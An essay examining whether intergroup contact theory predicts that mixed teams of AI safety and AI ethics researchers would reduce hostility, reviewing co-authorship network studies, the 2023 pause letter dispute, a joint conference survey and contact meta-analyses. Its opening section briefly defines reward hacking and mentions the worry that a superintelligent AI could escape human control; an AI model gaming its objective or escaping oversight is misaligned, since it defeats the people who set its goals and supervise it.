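# Intergroup contact theory and research teams that mix AI safety and AI ethics researchers

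## The two research communities and the theory of intergroup contact

Intergroup contact theory is the theory in social psychology that contact between members of two groups reduces prejudice between the groups under favourable conditions. Psychologists and sociologists in the United States developed it after the Second World War, largely from studies of Black and white Americans who shared ships, police forces and housing projects. Later researchers tested it on many other pairs of groups. Researchers in this field call a person's own group the ingroup and the other group the outgroup.

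Many people treat AI safety researchers and AI ethics researchers as two groups, though both study how AI systems can do harm and how to prevent it. They have quarrelled in public and tend to publish in different places. Several people who have studied the quarrel recommend having them work together. Whether contact theory gives any reason to expect good results depends on who these researchers are and what the theory explains.

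### Two communities with blurred edges

AI safety researchers study how to keep AI systems, especially very capable ones, under control and free of catastrophic failures. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could escape human control and possibly cause human extinction. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda, turned that worry into engineering problems, including how to prevent reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well without doing the job, and how people can supervise systems whose work is too large or difficult to check by hand. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, supplied much of the moral case for the field.

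Safety researchers usually use technical methods. They attack a model to find its failures (red-teaming), trace which parts of a network produce a given behaviour (mechanistic interpretability), or monitor the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

AI ethics researchers study fairness, accountability and the social harms of AI systems, mostly those already in use. Their field draws on critical theory, applied ethics, and science and technology studies. They ask whether an automated decision system treats some groups worse than others, whether people it rejects can appeal, and whether people consented to having their data collected for it. They audit systems for bias, involve affected people in the design process, propose regulation, and write standard documents that describe a dataset or model and its limits.

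According to Roytburg and Miller, the two communities diagnose problems differently. Safety researchers often look for a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers look for a social system that has passed old inequalities on to the model. If a model that screens job applications rejects too many women, a safety researcher will reasonably ask what the developers trained it to maximise, and an ethics researcher will reasonably ask whose past hiring decisions went into the data and who defined a good applicant.

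The venues differ too. Ethics researchers have two main conferences of their own, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), both of which began in 2018. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) found no peer-reviewed conference devoted to safety alone. To collect a comparable set of safety papers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had to add preprints from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers to the published work. Researchers in one field can therefore have productive careers while rarely meeting those in the other, and co-authorship counts show that members of each group write mostly with one another.

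Even so, the labels don't divide researchers cleanly. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found both fields working on how to explain a model's decisions, on unreliable benchmarks, on weak governance, and on how to learn what people value and build it into a system. Roytburg and Miller counted safety and ethics keywords in papers from twelve conferences and classed authors as "mixed" if their papers contained both kinds. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection, 51% were mixed, 27% purely safety and 22% purely ethics. The 51% figure is generous, because a single ethics keyword in one paper is enough to make a safety author mixed. Vocabulary is also a poor guide to which community a person feels part of. Still, the results show that the two groups have something in common.

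Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, calls the difference between the two fields mostly one of emphasis. Häggström, a mathematician who places his own contributions mainly on the safety side, also advises against the common practice of assigning near-term problems to ethics and long-term ones to safety, because many experts now expect the events that worry safety researchers to happen within years. He recounts that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson took a year's leave in 2022 to work on safety at OpenAI. Months earlier, Aaronson had thought the two terms were more or less synonyms, but he then learned that the two communities "despise each other".

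The best-known clash between AI safety and AI ethics researchers came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most advanced AI systems. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas recount in *Views on AI Aren't Binary* (2024) that some of the most deeply felt criticism came from researchers who were themselves working to reduce harm from AI. They objected that the letter dwelt on speculative dangers while companies were already hurting people. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument, the claim that attention to unlikely catastrophes takes money and talent away from work on harms that today fall mostly on marginalised people. The opposing complaint, which they call the scoping argument, is that demands for justice or inclusivity are often too vague for an engineer to act on.

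It is hard to say how much real dislike lies behind these arguments, because the evidence is mostly essays, interviews and social media posts, which over-represent combative people. Häggström thinks the hostility is lopsided, with calls for the other side to be quiet coming overwhelmingly from ethics researchers, but he is a safety researcher and may not be impartial. Bristow and colleagues see widespread goodwill on both sides and argue that the two-camp picture is false, but they think it still affects how much people trust each other and collaborate.

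### Allport's hypothesis and the four conditions

The Harvard psychologist Gordon Allport gave the standard statement of contact theory in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), though Pettigrew and Tropp, in *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (2006), credit the sociologist Robin Williams with an initial version in 1947. Allport began with the popular hope that one could destroy stereotypes "merely by assembling people" of different races and religions. Hewstone (2003), in *Intergroup contact*, recalls Allport's reply that "the case is not so simple".

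Allport proposed instead that prejudice, unless deeply rooted in a person's character, will yield to "equal status contact between minority and majority groups in the pursuit of common goals". He expected a much larger effect where institutions approve of the contact and where it leads people to see their common interests and common humanity. Later writers reduced the proposal to four conditions. *Intergroup Contact Theory* (Pettigrew, 1998) gives the usual list: equal status within the contact, common goals, cooperation, and the support of authorities, law or custom.

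For example, suppose a bank assigns three lawyers and three programmers to rebuild its online loan application, and their two departments have a low opinion of each other.

The programmers and lawyers have equal status if members of either profession can change the design or stop it, but not if the programmers build for two months and the lawyers then judge the result. The condition concerns standing within the project, so it can hold even if the bank pays its lawyers more. Pettigrew adds that both groups must expect and perceive equal status, which a project plan cannot guarantee. Researchers have not settled how much rank outside the project still matters. Pettigrew cites one study in which contact with lower-status members of an outgroup had negative effects, and another, in racially mixed high schools, in which equality within the situation mattered more than outside rank.

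A common goal would be to launch an application form by June that the regulator accepts. If the programmers' bonus depends on the launch date and the lawyers' on the number of complaints, the six people are working on the same project but don't have a common goal. Pettigrew's own example is a racially mixed sports team, where the players need each other to win and winning strengthens the effect.

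Cooperation means that the groups must depend on each other to reach the goal, without competing. The lawyers cannot write the consent text until they know what data the form stores, and the programmers cannot decide what to store until the lawyers tell them what the law allows. A manager could remove this dependence by giving the legal pages to one group and the technical pages to the other, then combining them at the end. The psychologist Elliot Aronson applied this condition in schools with the "jigsaw classroom", where each pupil learns one piece of a lesson and the others depend on them for it.

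Finally, the project needs the support of both the bank's management and office custom. A lawyer who eats lunch with the programmers should not face jokes about it in the legal department. Research on American public housing in the 1950s showed how much this matters. White tenants in desegregated housing expected their neighbours to approve of friendliness towards Black residents, while those in segregated housing feared that other whites would shun them for it.

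Pettigrew changed his view on whether contact needs all of Allport's four conditions to reduce prejudice. In 1998 he still considered them essential and proposed a fifth, the opportunity to become friends. Eight years later, Pettigrew and Tropp reviewed 515 studies and concluded that contact typically reduces prejudice even without the conditions, but reduces it more when they are present. They also concluded that the conditions work best together and cannot be treated as independent of one another. A team that lacks one condition may therefore still benefit from contact, though there is reason to expect a smaller benefit.

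### How contact changes attitudes

Allport wrote about when contact works and very little about how. Pettigrew filled the gap with four processes that he expected to overlap.

The most obvious way contact could reduce prejudice is through learning about the outgroup, as people meet its members and correct their false beliefs about them. Allport had this mechanism in mind, but it turns out to be weak. Hewstone (2009), in *Living Apart, Living Together?*, describes the measured effects of knowledge as "rather meagre". This is partly because stereotypes often survive counterexamples. A programmer who meets one patient, funny lawyer can treat that lawyer as an exception. Pettigrew cites an analysis by the psychologists Rothbart and John, on which a stereotype changes only if people see behaviour that starkly contradicts it, see it often and in many settings, and see it from group members who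 strike them as typical.

Contact can also change attitudes by changing behaviour first. Someone who has to cooperate with members of an outgroup every day acts friendly before feeling friendly, and their feelings may then change to match their behaviour. Repetition helps because familiar encounters become comfortable.

Contact can also reduce prejudice by creating emotional ties. First meetings between groups often make people anxious, even people without prejudice, and anxious people fall back on stereotypes. Continued contact usually lowers the anxiety and sometimes leads to friendship. Pettigrew put great weight on friendship because of surveys of more than 3,800 people in France, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. Living in a mixed neighbourhood made respondents more likely to have a friend from another group, and those with such friends felt more warmly towards minorities, but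 the neighbourhood had no direct relationship with those feelings. Prejudiced people also avoid such friendships, which explains some of the correlation, but in Pettigrew's statistical model the path from friendship to lower prejudice was stronger than the reverse path (−0.21 against −0.14). If this is right, seating safety and ethics researchers in the same corridor does little unless they get to know each other, which takes time.

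The remaining process is ingroup reappraisal, in which people who spend time with an outgroup learn that their own group's customs are not the only way to do things. The Europeans with friends from other groups also expressed less national pride. Nobody has measured an equivalent among AI researchers, but a safety researcher who watches a colleague interview people who lost benefits because of an algorithm might stop thinking of a benchmark score as the only respectable kind of evidence.

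### From the people in the room to the whole group

All of this could happen without changing the wider conflict. The six people at the bank might become fond of each other while every other lawyer and programmer carries on as before, and the six might still think that *most* lawyers are obstructive. When a better attitude towards the people someone has met spreads to their whole group, researchers call it generalisation. Pettigrew and Tropp call it the critical question, since even critics of the theory usually grant that participants come to like each other. In large communities, the effect of contact on the wider conflict depends almost entirely on generalisation, because no team can include more than a tiny share of the members.

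Attitudes formed in one situation can also fail to carry over to another. Pettigrew reports that white American soldiers in the Second World War thought much better of Black soldiers after fighting beside them, but still wanted separate military shops. Catholic and Protestant farmers in Northern Ireland helped each other with farm work but otherwise stayed apart.

*Intergroup Contact Theory*, by Müller, Ninković and colleagues, describes a more recent and much better controlled example, a football league in northern Iraq. The political scientist Salma Mousa recruited teams of Christian men in a town that ISIS had occupied, and randomly chose half the teams to receive three Muslim players each. She designed the league to meet all of Allport's conditions. After an eight-week season, Christians from the mixed teams were over 15 percentage points more likely than those from all-Christian teams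 to vote for a Muslim opponent as the league's best sportsman. They were also more likely to sign up for another mixed season, and many were still training with their Muslim teammates six months later. But they were no more willing than the other Christian players to visit a restaurant in a mostly Muslim city, and no more trusting of Muslim strangers.

One explanation for results like these is typicality, or how representative of the outgroup a person seems. Hewstone describes an experiment in which Dutch students worked on a cooperative task with a Turkish partner, who was secretly part of the research team. The experimenter mentioned the partner's ethnicity in only some of the groups. The students liked the partner equally well either way, but they rated Turkish people in general more highly only when the experimenter had mentioned it. Without that cue, they apparently didn't generalize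 from their partner to other Turkish people.

This creates a problem, according to Pettigrew, because people seek out others who resemble them. Those who mix across group lines therefore tend to be atypical of their own group, and atypical people are the least effective at changing minds about that group. His answer was to keep group labels in the background while people get to know each other and bring them into the open afterwards. In a laboratory study by the psychologist Stuart Cook that followed this sequence, prejudiced white participants ran an imaginary railway with a Black partner over 40 sessions, and the partner spoke about her experience of discrimination only after rapport had developed. About 40% of the participants changed their racial attitudes sharply, versus 12% of a comparison group, although others hardly changed.

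The problem seems acute for AI researchers. The people most likely to volunteer for a joint team already publish in both vocabularies, so a sceptical colleague can dismiss them as not really safety people, or not really ethics people. A person's research field is also not visible. Unless team members talk about which field they come from, working together may give them nothing to generalise to the other community.

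### Dislike, cooperation and agreement

A mixed team might change how much its members dislike the other group, how willing they are to work with it, or how much they agree with its views. Contact theory was developed to address the first of these. Its subject is prejudice, which Müller and colleagues define as a negative attitude towards a group and its members, often based on stereotypes rather than experience.

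The two communities hold caricatures of each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list some of them: that safety researchers are all committed to strong longtermism (the view that effects on the far future matter most morally), or that ethics researchers deny what AI systems can do. A few months of shared work could plausibly dispel beliefs like these, because colleagues often don't fit them.

Willingness to work together is a different outcome, and it can move on its own. The Northern Irish farmers cooperated without closeness. Mousa's players wanted another mixed season while they went on distrusting Muslims they had not met. For a research manager this may be the outcome that matters most, since two people who find each other tiresome can still write a good paper. It also depends on things outside anyone's attitudes. If safety and ethics researchers compete for one fixed budget, liking each other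 will not enlarge it. (Whether they do is open. Häggström cites an analysis in which ethics work *gained* attention and resources during 2023, when fears of catastrophe filled the news, but he does not regard it as conclusive.)

The analogy with ethnic prejudice fails when the goal is agreement. A psychologist can count any fall in hostility towards an ethnic minority as an improvement, but less scientific disagreement is not always better. Whether advanced AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe is a factual question, and Häggström is right to treat it as a core issue between the communities, because the distraction argument is far stronger if the risk is imaginary. Friendship between researchers is not evidence either way. It might make them listen longer to the evidence that exists, but it might equally make them drop a sound objection to spare a friend's feelings, which could raise questionnaire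 scores while harming research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh raise a related doubt about merging the communities, since separate groups can pursue independent lines of inquiry that a forced synthesis would dilute.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that assigns safety and ethics researchers to work together and measures what changes. The evidence has to come from other groups who have shared a factory floor, a classroom or a laboratory, and from the few cases where people with opposed views of AI have worked on something together. The questions for each case are whether dislike, cooperation or agreement changed, which of Allport's conditions were in place when it did, and whether the change spread to anyone who did not take part.

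## How often safety and ethics researchers meet and work together now

Nobody appears to have counted how often safety and ethics researchers share an office or a meeting, but two pairs of researchers have measured something close to it. One pair looked at who writes papers together, and the other at whether people in each field discuss the other field in print. Their results suggest that researchers in the two fields mostly don't write together or discuss each other's field. Overt hostility is easier to find in open letters, magazines and social media than in research papers.

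### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller started from 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. In a trial on papers they had sorted by hand, the ethics keywords matched 56% of the papers they should have excluded, and the safety keywords matched 41%, so they had a language model read each title and abstract and remove papers that were mainly about something else. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

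Each paper then received a score equal to its number of safety keywords divided by its total number of safety and ethics keywords. Papers that scored 1 counted as purely safety, those that scored 0 as purely ethics, and the rest as mixed. Only 9.5% of the papers were mixed.

The share of mixed authors is much higher among those with two or more papers (51%) because each author's score combines all their papers. Another paper can move an author from pure to mixed but never back, so authors who publish more are more likely to be counted as mixed.

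The keyword lists have the same effect. "Jailbreaking", "honesty", "testing" and "validation" are safety keywords, while "transparency", "hate speech" and "copyright" are ethics keywords. An engineer who jailbreaks a chatbot to see whether it will produce hate speech uses words from both lists, but may never have met an ethics researcher or read their work.

Roytburg and Miller's main result is that 83.1% of co-authorship ties join two people on the same side. If two equally large groups chose their partners at random, the figure would be about 50%. The other 17% of ties must involve mixed authors, although Roytburg and Miller describe the ties they counted as linking people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. Under their own rule, a joint paper by a purely safety author and a purely ethics author would make at least one of them mixed. They presumably placed each mixed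 author on whichever side that author's keywords favoured.

The labelling method also produces part of the result. Authors are labelled by their papers, so two people who write about fairness together both move towards the ethics end of the scale. Roytburg and Miller compared their figure with networks with randomly shuffled labels, but shuffling also removes this effect, so the comparison can't show how much of the 83.1% reflects a preference for certain colleagues. Labels based on something other than the papers being analysed, such as people's departments or the fields they say they belong to, would be better. The preference is probably weaker than it appears from the 83.1% figure, though it would be surprising if it disappeared.

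A second finding, that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, has been widely repeated because it is in the abstract. In the detailed results, the figure is for authors rather than papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains linking someone in safety to someone in ethics. When the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, the share was still 86.4%. A few prolific people with many co-authors are on most of the short routes through this network, however it is divided into two groups, so the figure is very little evidence about safety and ethics in particular.

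In the co-authorship network, 16.9% of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author are connected within five steps, compared with 21.5% if the labels were random. But only 15.0% of pairs within ethics are connected within five steps, against 23.6% of pairs within safety, so by this measure ethics authors are slightly further from one another than from safety authors. The network looks like a fairly dense safety cluster next to a much looser ethics cluster. By seven steps, the difference between cross-group and within-group pairs is no longer statistically significant.

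Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, which are papers posted online without peer review. Their reasons were sensible. Many preprints later appear at conferences and could be counted twice, and searching for them through known authors would have distorted the network. But the exclusion reduces coverage of safety more than of ethics. The two main ethics conferences supplied 1,349 of the 6,442 papers, while the nearest safety equivalent, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, supplied 112. Safety researchers who publish mainly on a laboratory's website are missing, and many of the remaining "safety authors" are probably machine learning academics who study robustness or interpretability. If these academics have more ethics colleagues than people at safety organisations do, the two fields look closer in this network than they are. The exclusion could also hide joint reports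 that never went to a conference, which would make the fields look further apart. It isn't clear which error is larger.

### Whether authors engage with the other field

People can write separately and still read each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for signs of this in 3,555 papers, about half from each field, in a study they first released in March 2026 and later revised. They distinguish four modes of engagement:

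- In *radical confrontation*, an author tries to discredit the other field.
- In *disengagement*, an author leaves the other field's arguments alone.
- In *compartmentalized coexistence*, concerns from both fields appear side by side, but the author doesn't take up the disagreements between them. At a conference this would mean parallel sessions with separate audiences.
- In *critical bridging*, an author faces the disagreements and still tries to build something that both fields can use.

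They had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, read each paper and score it from 1 to 4 on engagement and integration. The engagement score measures how directly the paper addresses the other field's positions, from never mentioning them to making them the central topic. The integration score measures how far the paper combines the two fields' ideas. A paper gets a 1 for integration if its author stays within one field or treats the other only as an opponent, and a 4 if the author builds a joint framework. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high. The table leaves out 19 papers whose full text was not online.

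| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Disengagement therefore accounts for 95.4% of the papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model by scoring 272 papers themselves, including the 172 it had first placed in one of the three rare modes and 100 disengaged papers chosen at random. Their scores matched the model's only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They then read the model's reasons for the scores they disagreed with and changed their own if persuaded, which raised kappa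 to 0.68 and 0.62. The lower values are the better guide to the model's reliability, because the revised scores were no longer independent of the model's.

Mistakes of this size matter much more for the small categories than for the large one. If 2% of the papers the model labeled disengaged were mislabeled, another 67 papers would join the 163 in the rare modes, and the proportions of those modes could change a lot. Disengaged papers would still make up more than 93% of the total.

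It is less certain what "disengagement" means. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to engage, but the scores don't measure intent. Someone writing about outlier detection has no particular reason to bring up facial recognition and civil rights. There is also no baseline for comparison. If the same model scored papers from two subfields with no quarrel, such as computer vision and speech recognition, it would presumably rate most of them as disengaged too. The 95.4% shows that there is little written exchange between the fields, but not that researchers are refusing to engage.

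Even so, researchers in each field ignore the other in print far more often than they attack it. Only 32 of the 3,536 scored papers (0.9%) are confrontational, and bridging papers outnumber them almost two to one. About 75% of ethics papers don't mention safety, and about 60% of safety papers don't mention ethics. Most members of a team drawn at random from these authors would never have published an argument about the other field. Their private opinions could be harsher than their papers, since reviewers and editors tend to remove insults.

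Most of the hostility in print comes from ethics researchers, who wrote 26 of the 32 confrontational papers. Among papers that mention the other field, 5.5% of those from ethics were confrontational, compared with 0.9% of those from safety. One argument in the confrontational ethics papers is that worrying about losing control of AI presumes that the systems work, when many of those in use don't. The imbalance matches Häggström's impression that the calls for silence come mostly from ethics. It doesn't show that ethics researchers are more prejudiced. Researchers who believe a rival field has more money and influence have a reason to attack it in public, while those in the rival field can ignore the attacks with little risk.

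The two fields also collaborate and clash over specific subjects. Roughly a third of both the bridging and the confrontational papers deal with moral reasoning, and a similar share deal with reward modelling, which means training a system on a learned estimate of what people prefer. Each subject appears in only about a tenth of the disengaged papers. A fifth of the disengaged papers deal with robustness against attack, but none of the bridging or confrontational ones do. Safety researchers have methods for teaching a system human preferences, and ethics researchers want to know whose preferences those are and whether anyone can combine them fairly.

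### The pause letter and the distraction argument

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that a collection of papers may miss what happens on social media and online forums. The tone there can be quite different, as it was in the exchange over the 2023 pause letter.

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a 2023 letter from the Future of Life Institute, called for a pause on AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and asked governments to impose the pause if the laboratories did not act quickly. More than 31,000 people signed it. The letter opens by claiming that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks to society and humanity. The first work it cites in support is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, and one of the best-known papers in AI ethics.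 The same footnote then cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

The *Stochastic Parrots* authors objected within days. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, some of which they had made two years earlier, but thought these were "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype" about imaginary digital minds, according to their statement as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. The summary in DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* attributes present harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". These researchers think talk of machines escaping human control draws attention away from the companies responsible. Elon Musk's involvement probably added to their distrust, since he had signed the letter and his foundation was a major donor to the institute behind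 the letter, as Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* noted.

The Future of Life Institute replied on 31 March with *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which describes discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers as "also deeply concerning" and says that present and future dangers are "not mutually exclusive challenges". According to the page, the institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and with the heads of several non-profits.

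The two sides' demands overlapped considerably. The letter's signatories asked for watermarks on synthetic media, independent audits and legal liability for harm caused by AI. Its critics asked for transparency, accountability and an end to exploitative labour practices. A committee with members from both communities could probably have agreed on a page of common recommendations, though not on the pause itself or on the letter's opening paragraph. They disagreed largely about emphasis, and about one group using the other's work to support a story that the other group rejects.

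The criticism that lasted longest was the distraction argument. Sarah Myers West is managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. In the institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, she objects that the letter's focus on hypothetical risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". That June, the editors of the journal *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow’s AI doomsday", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. In August, Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* listed wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography as the real threat.

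The causal claim that talk of extinction distracts politicians from current harms needs more support than it usually gets. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates two of its steps: talk of extinction must cause politicians to focus on future developments, and that focus must take something away from work on current harms. Either step could fail. Politicians might be worrying about future AI for other reasons, or a minister who starts to worry about extinction might also become more willing to regulate hiring software. The paper finds the argument largely unsupported, since attention to immediate harms has not fallen and has sometimes grown alongside discussion of existential risk.

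In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested the argument on members of the public. They ran three preregistered experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people from an online panel, most of them American and the rest British. Some participants read five news items about AI as an existential threat, some read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, some read five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten all the items in the style of the *New York Times* to keep their tone consistent. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

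The existential news items made people more worried about catastrophe, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause it by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the first and third experiments. In the first experiment, concern about immediate harms also rose slightly, by 0.18 points, when it should have fallen if the distraction argument were right.

The result most favourable to the distraction argument came from the second experiment, where people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of tests, this difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). In the third, larger experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and indistinguishable from zero. People in every group thought immediate harms were more likely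 than existential ones. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a fair reading of their data.

But ethics researchers' argument is mostly about institutions. A participant can rate two dangers at eight out of ten, while a foundation with one grant to award or a regulator with six staff has to choose between them. Reading five short news items is also a much weaker influence than years of headlines and lobbying. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, counts the experiments as evidence against a simple version of the argument, in which individuals get distracted. It leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

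Better evidence on where the money goes could therefore settle part of the dispute between the two communities, but it might not make them like each other. For example, Hoes's finding was welcome news for safety researchers, but when she announced it on social media she described the existential risks as "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers write, accepts the finding but calls the phrase "beyond obnoxious".

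### A conference for both communities

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) holds an annual conference meant for both communities, which draws academics, companies, non-profits and government officials. It is the most visible attempt to bring the two communities together in person. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) recruited most of the participants for *Studying People to Study AI* through the 2026 meeting. They surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, mainly to learn why so few people in the field run studies with human participants, but they also asked about collaboration.

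The researchers were grouped by type of work rather than by community. The 32 technical researchers train and evaluate models or work on alignment and interpretability, and the 26 sociotechnical researchers include those who do empirical work on ethics and fairness. Another 25 work in governance and 10 in normative fields such as philosophy. "Technical" is a rough stand-in for safety, because someone who designs fairness algorithms would also count as technical.

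Each respondent rated how often they collaborated with each area, from never to always. Technical researchers collaborated across areas significantly less than sociotechnical and governance researchers did. The normative group was too small to test. The technical researchers' result is a little surprising because 77 of the 93 respondents said they worked in more than one area, but it seems people can work in two areas and still collaborate mostly with people from one.

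Some of the interviews suggest that the obstacle is practical. One philosopher thought that the communities' methods differed but "the mental structure is the same", and that the hard part was finding the right people. If that is true of most researchers, introductions would help a lot.

Other interviews suggest differences in standing. One governance researcher felt that the conference still leaned towards safety because "the safety groups have money and presence". A sociotechnical researcher thought that attempts at bridging "didn't quite work this year", and Bo and colleagues report that the opportunities for it seemed superficial. These are the views of only two of the 17 interviewees, but the survey supports the idea that researchers rank one another's methods. Participants judged how useful various methods would be for studying four AI risks, including the loss of programming skills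 and human extinction. Technical researchers preferred methods involving people significantly less than sociotechnical researchers did. One technical researcher said in her interview that she avoided human studies because she wanted recognition as a theorist, and feared that colleagues would think she was there only because she was a woman, doing "'woman' research".

The methods also differ greatly in cost. One interviewee said a computational paper costs less than $1,000, while another had lost the grant for a study of human–AI interaction that would have cost about $300,000. When a joint project runs short of money, the human study is the obvious thing to cut, but cutting it removes much of the work the sociotechnical members joined to do.

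Conference programmes can also keep the two groups apart. Roytburg and Miller, whose study appeared in the IASEAI proceedings in July 2026, observe that calls for papers, including IASEAI's, still tend to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. An ethics researcher could therefore spend a whole conference in ethics sessions and meet safety researchers only during breaks. Roytburg and Miller propose joint tracks and workshops that require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both sides. Whether or not closer ties are desirable, this requirement would make the researchers depend on each other, which sharing a venue does not.

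The survey probably makes the field look friendlier than it is. People who attend a joint conference and then volunteer for a study about research methods are likely to be more open to other disciplines than other researchers are. Only seven of the 93 respondents worked in industry, although companies do much of the most influential safety research. Bo and colleagues expect the differences between disciplines to be larger in reality. They also surveyed people only once, so their data cannot show whether anyone's opinion of the other community improved during the conference.

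## What 41 preregistered contact experiments found

Psychologists, economists and political scientists have run hundreds of studies of how contact with another group changes people's opinions of it. Since 2006, several of them have pooled the results, finding average effects from about 0.4 standard deviations (SD) down to 0.08. A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary, and using it as the unit lets readers compare studies with different scales. If half of a group would answer yes to a question such as "Would you join a mixed team?", an effect of 0.4 SD would raise the share to 70%, and an effect of 0.08 SD to 54%. Colleagues would probably notice the first change but would need a large survey to detect the second.

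### Why the estimates fell

The highest figure comes from Pettigrew and Tropp's 2006 review, whose 515 studies gave an average of 0.43 SD. *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp* (Paluck, Green and Green, 2019) reports that only 5% of those studies were experiments. Another 71% were surveys, and the rest compared people who had and had not gone through some programme, without assigning them at random. Surveys overstate the effect of contact if people with little prejudice are more likely to seek it out.

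Paluck and colleagues kept only experiments that assigned contact at random and measured the outcome at least a day after contact began. The 27 that qualified had an average effect of 0.39 SD, so removing self-selection made almost no difference.

But the smaller experiments tended to report larger effects, which is a common sign of publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish striking results and leave others unpublished. A small experiment reaches statistical significance only if its measured effect is large, so if insignificant results go unpublished, the small experiments that are published exaggerate the effect. Researchers had registered a detailed analysis plan in advance for three of the 27 experiments. The average effect in those three was 0.016 SD, compared with 0.45 SD in the others.

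Three experiments are too few to settle much. Clochard (2022), in *Contact Interventions*, pooled 37 papers and still found an average effect of 0.33 SD. In a 2024 update with 44 papers, the average fell to 0.22 SD. It was about 0.13 SD for the 13 preregistered experiments, whose main outcomes the researchers had publicly recorded before analysing the results. Lowe (2025), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, then collected 41 preregistered experiments and found an average of 0.08 SD.

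The newest estimate is higher again, so the estimates have not fallen steadily towards zero. Clochard (2026), in *Reducing Prejudice*, pooled 61 papers on face-to-face contact and found an average effect of 0.29 SD. The registered experiments among them averaged 0.15 SD.

| Review | Studies pooled | Average effect | Preregistered experiments only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006 | 515 studies, mostly surveys | 0.43 SD | None included |
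| Paluck and colleagues, 2019 | 27 experiments | 0.39 SD | 0.02 SD |
| Clochard's 2024 update | 44 papers | 0.22 SD | 0.13 SD |
| Lowe, 2025 | 41 experiments | 0.08 SD | 0.08 SD |
| Clochard, 2026 | 61 papers | 0.29 SD | 0.15 SD |

In every review that allows the comparison, preregistered experiments show much smaller effects than the rest. Clochard also found suspiciously many results just past the threshold for statistical significance, which suggests that some researchers tried several analyses and kept one that reached it. Correcting the 0.29 SD estimate for missing small studies lowered it to 0.24 SD. A harsher correction, which assumes that researchers got the significant positive results by choosing among analyses, gave 0.17 SD. Both corrected estimates are clearly above zero, so contact does seem to reduce prejudice on average, though the size of the effect is disputed.

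### How Lowe's method shrinks the estimate

Lowe, an economist, searched three public registries of research plans, rather than papers, for contact experiments registered by the end of 2023. Of 2,483 registrations that matched his keywords, 53 met his criteria, which included random assignment to contact between groups that already existed. He found results for 41 of these, with 39,623 participants in 23 countries. His average therefore includes experiments with dull results as well as exciting ones, although some bias could remain because he found no results for the other 12.

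For each experiment, Lowe averaged all the outcomes that the researchers had named in advance as their main ones, including those that showed no effect, and left out the rest. This matters because if a team measures ten unrelated outcomes and contact changes none of them, there is still about a 40% chance that at least one will be statistically significant by the usual test. The team could then sincerely come to believe that this outcome was the one that mattered all along. In Lowe's collection, large and small experiments have similar effects, and results don't cluster just past the significance threshold, so the method seems to have removed most of the bias.

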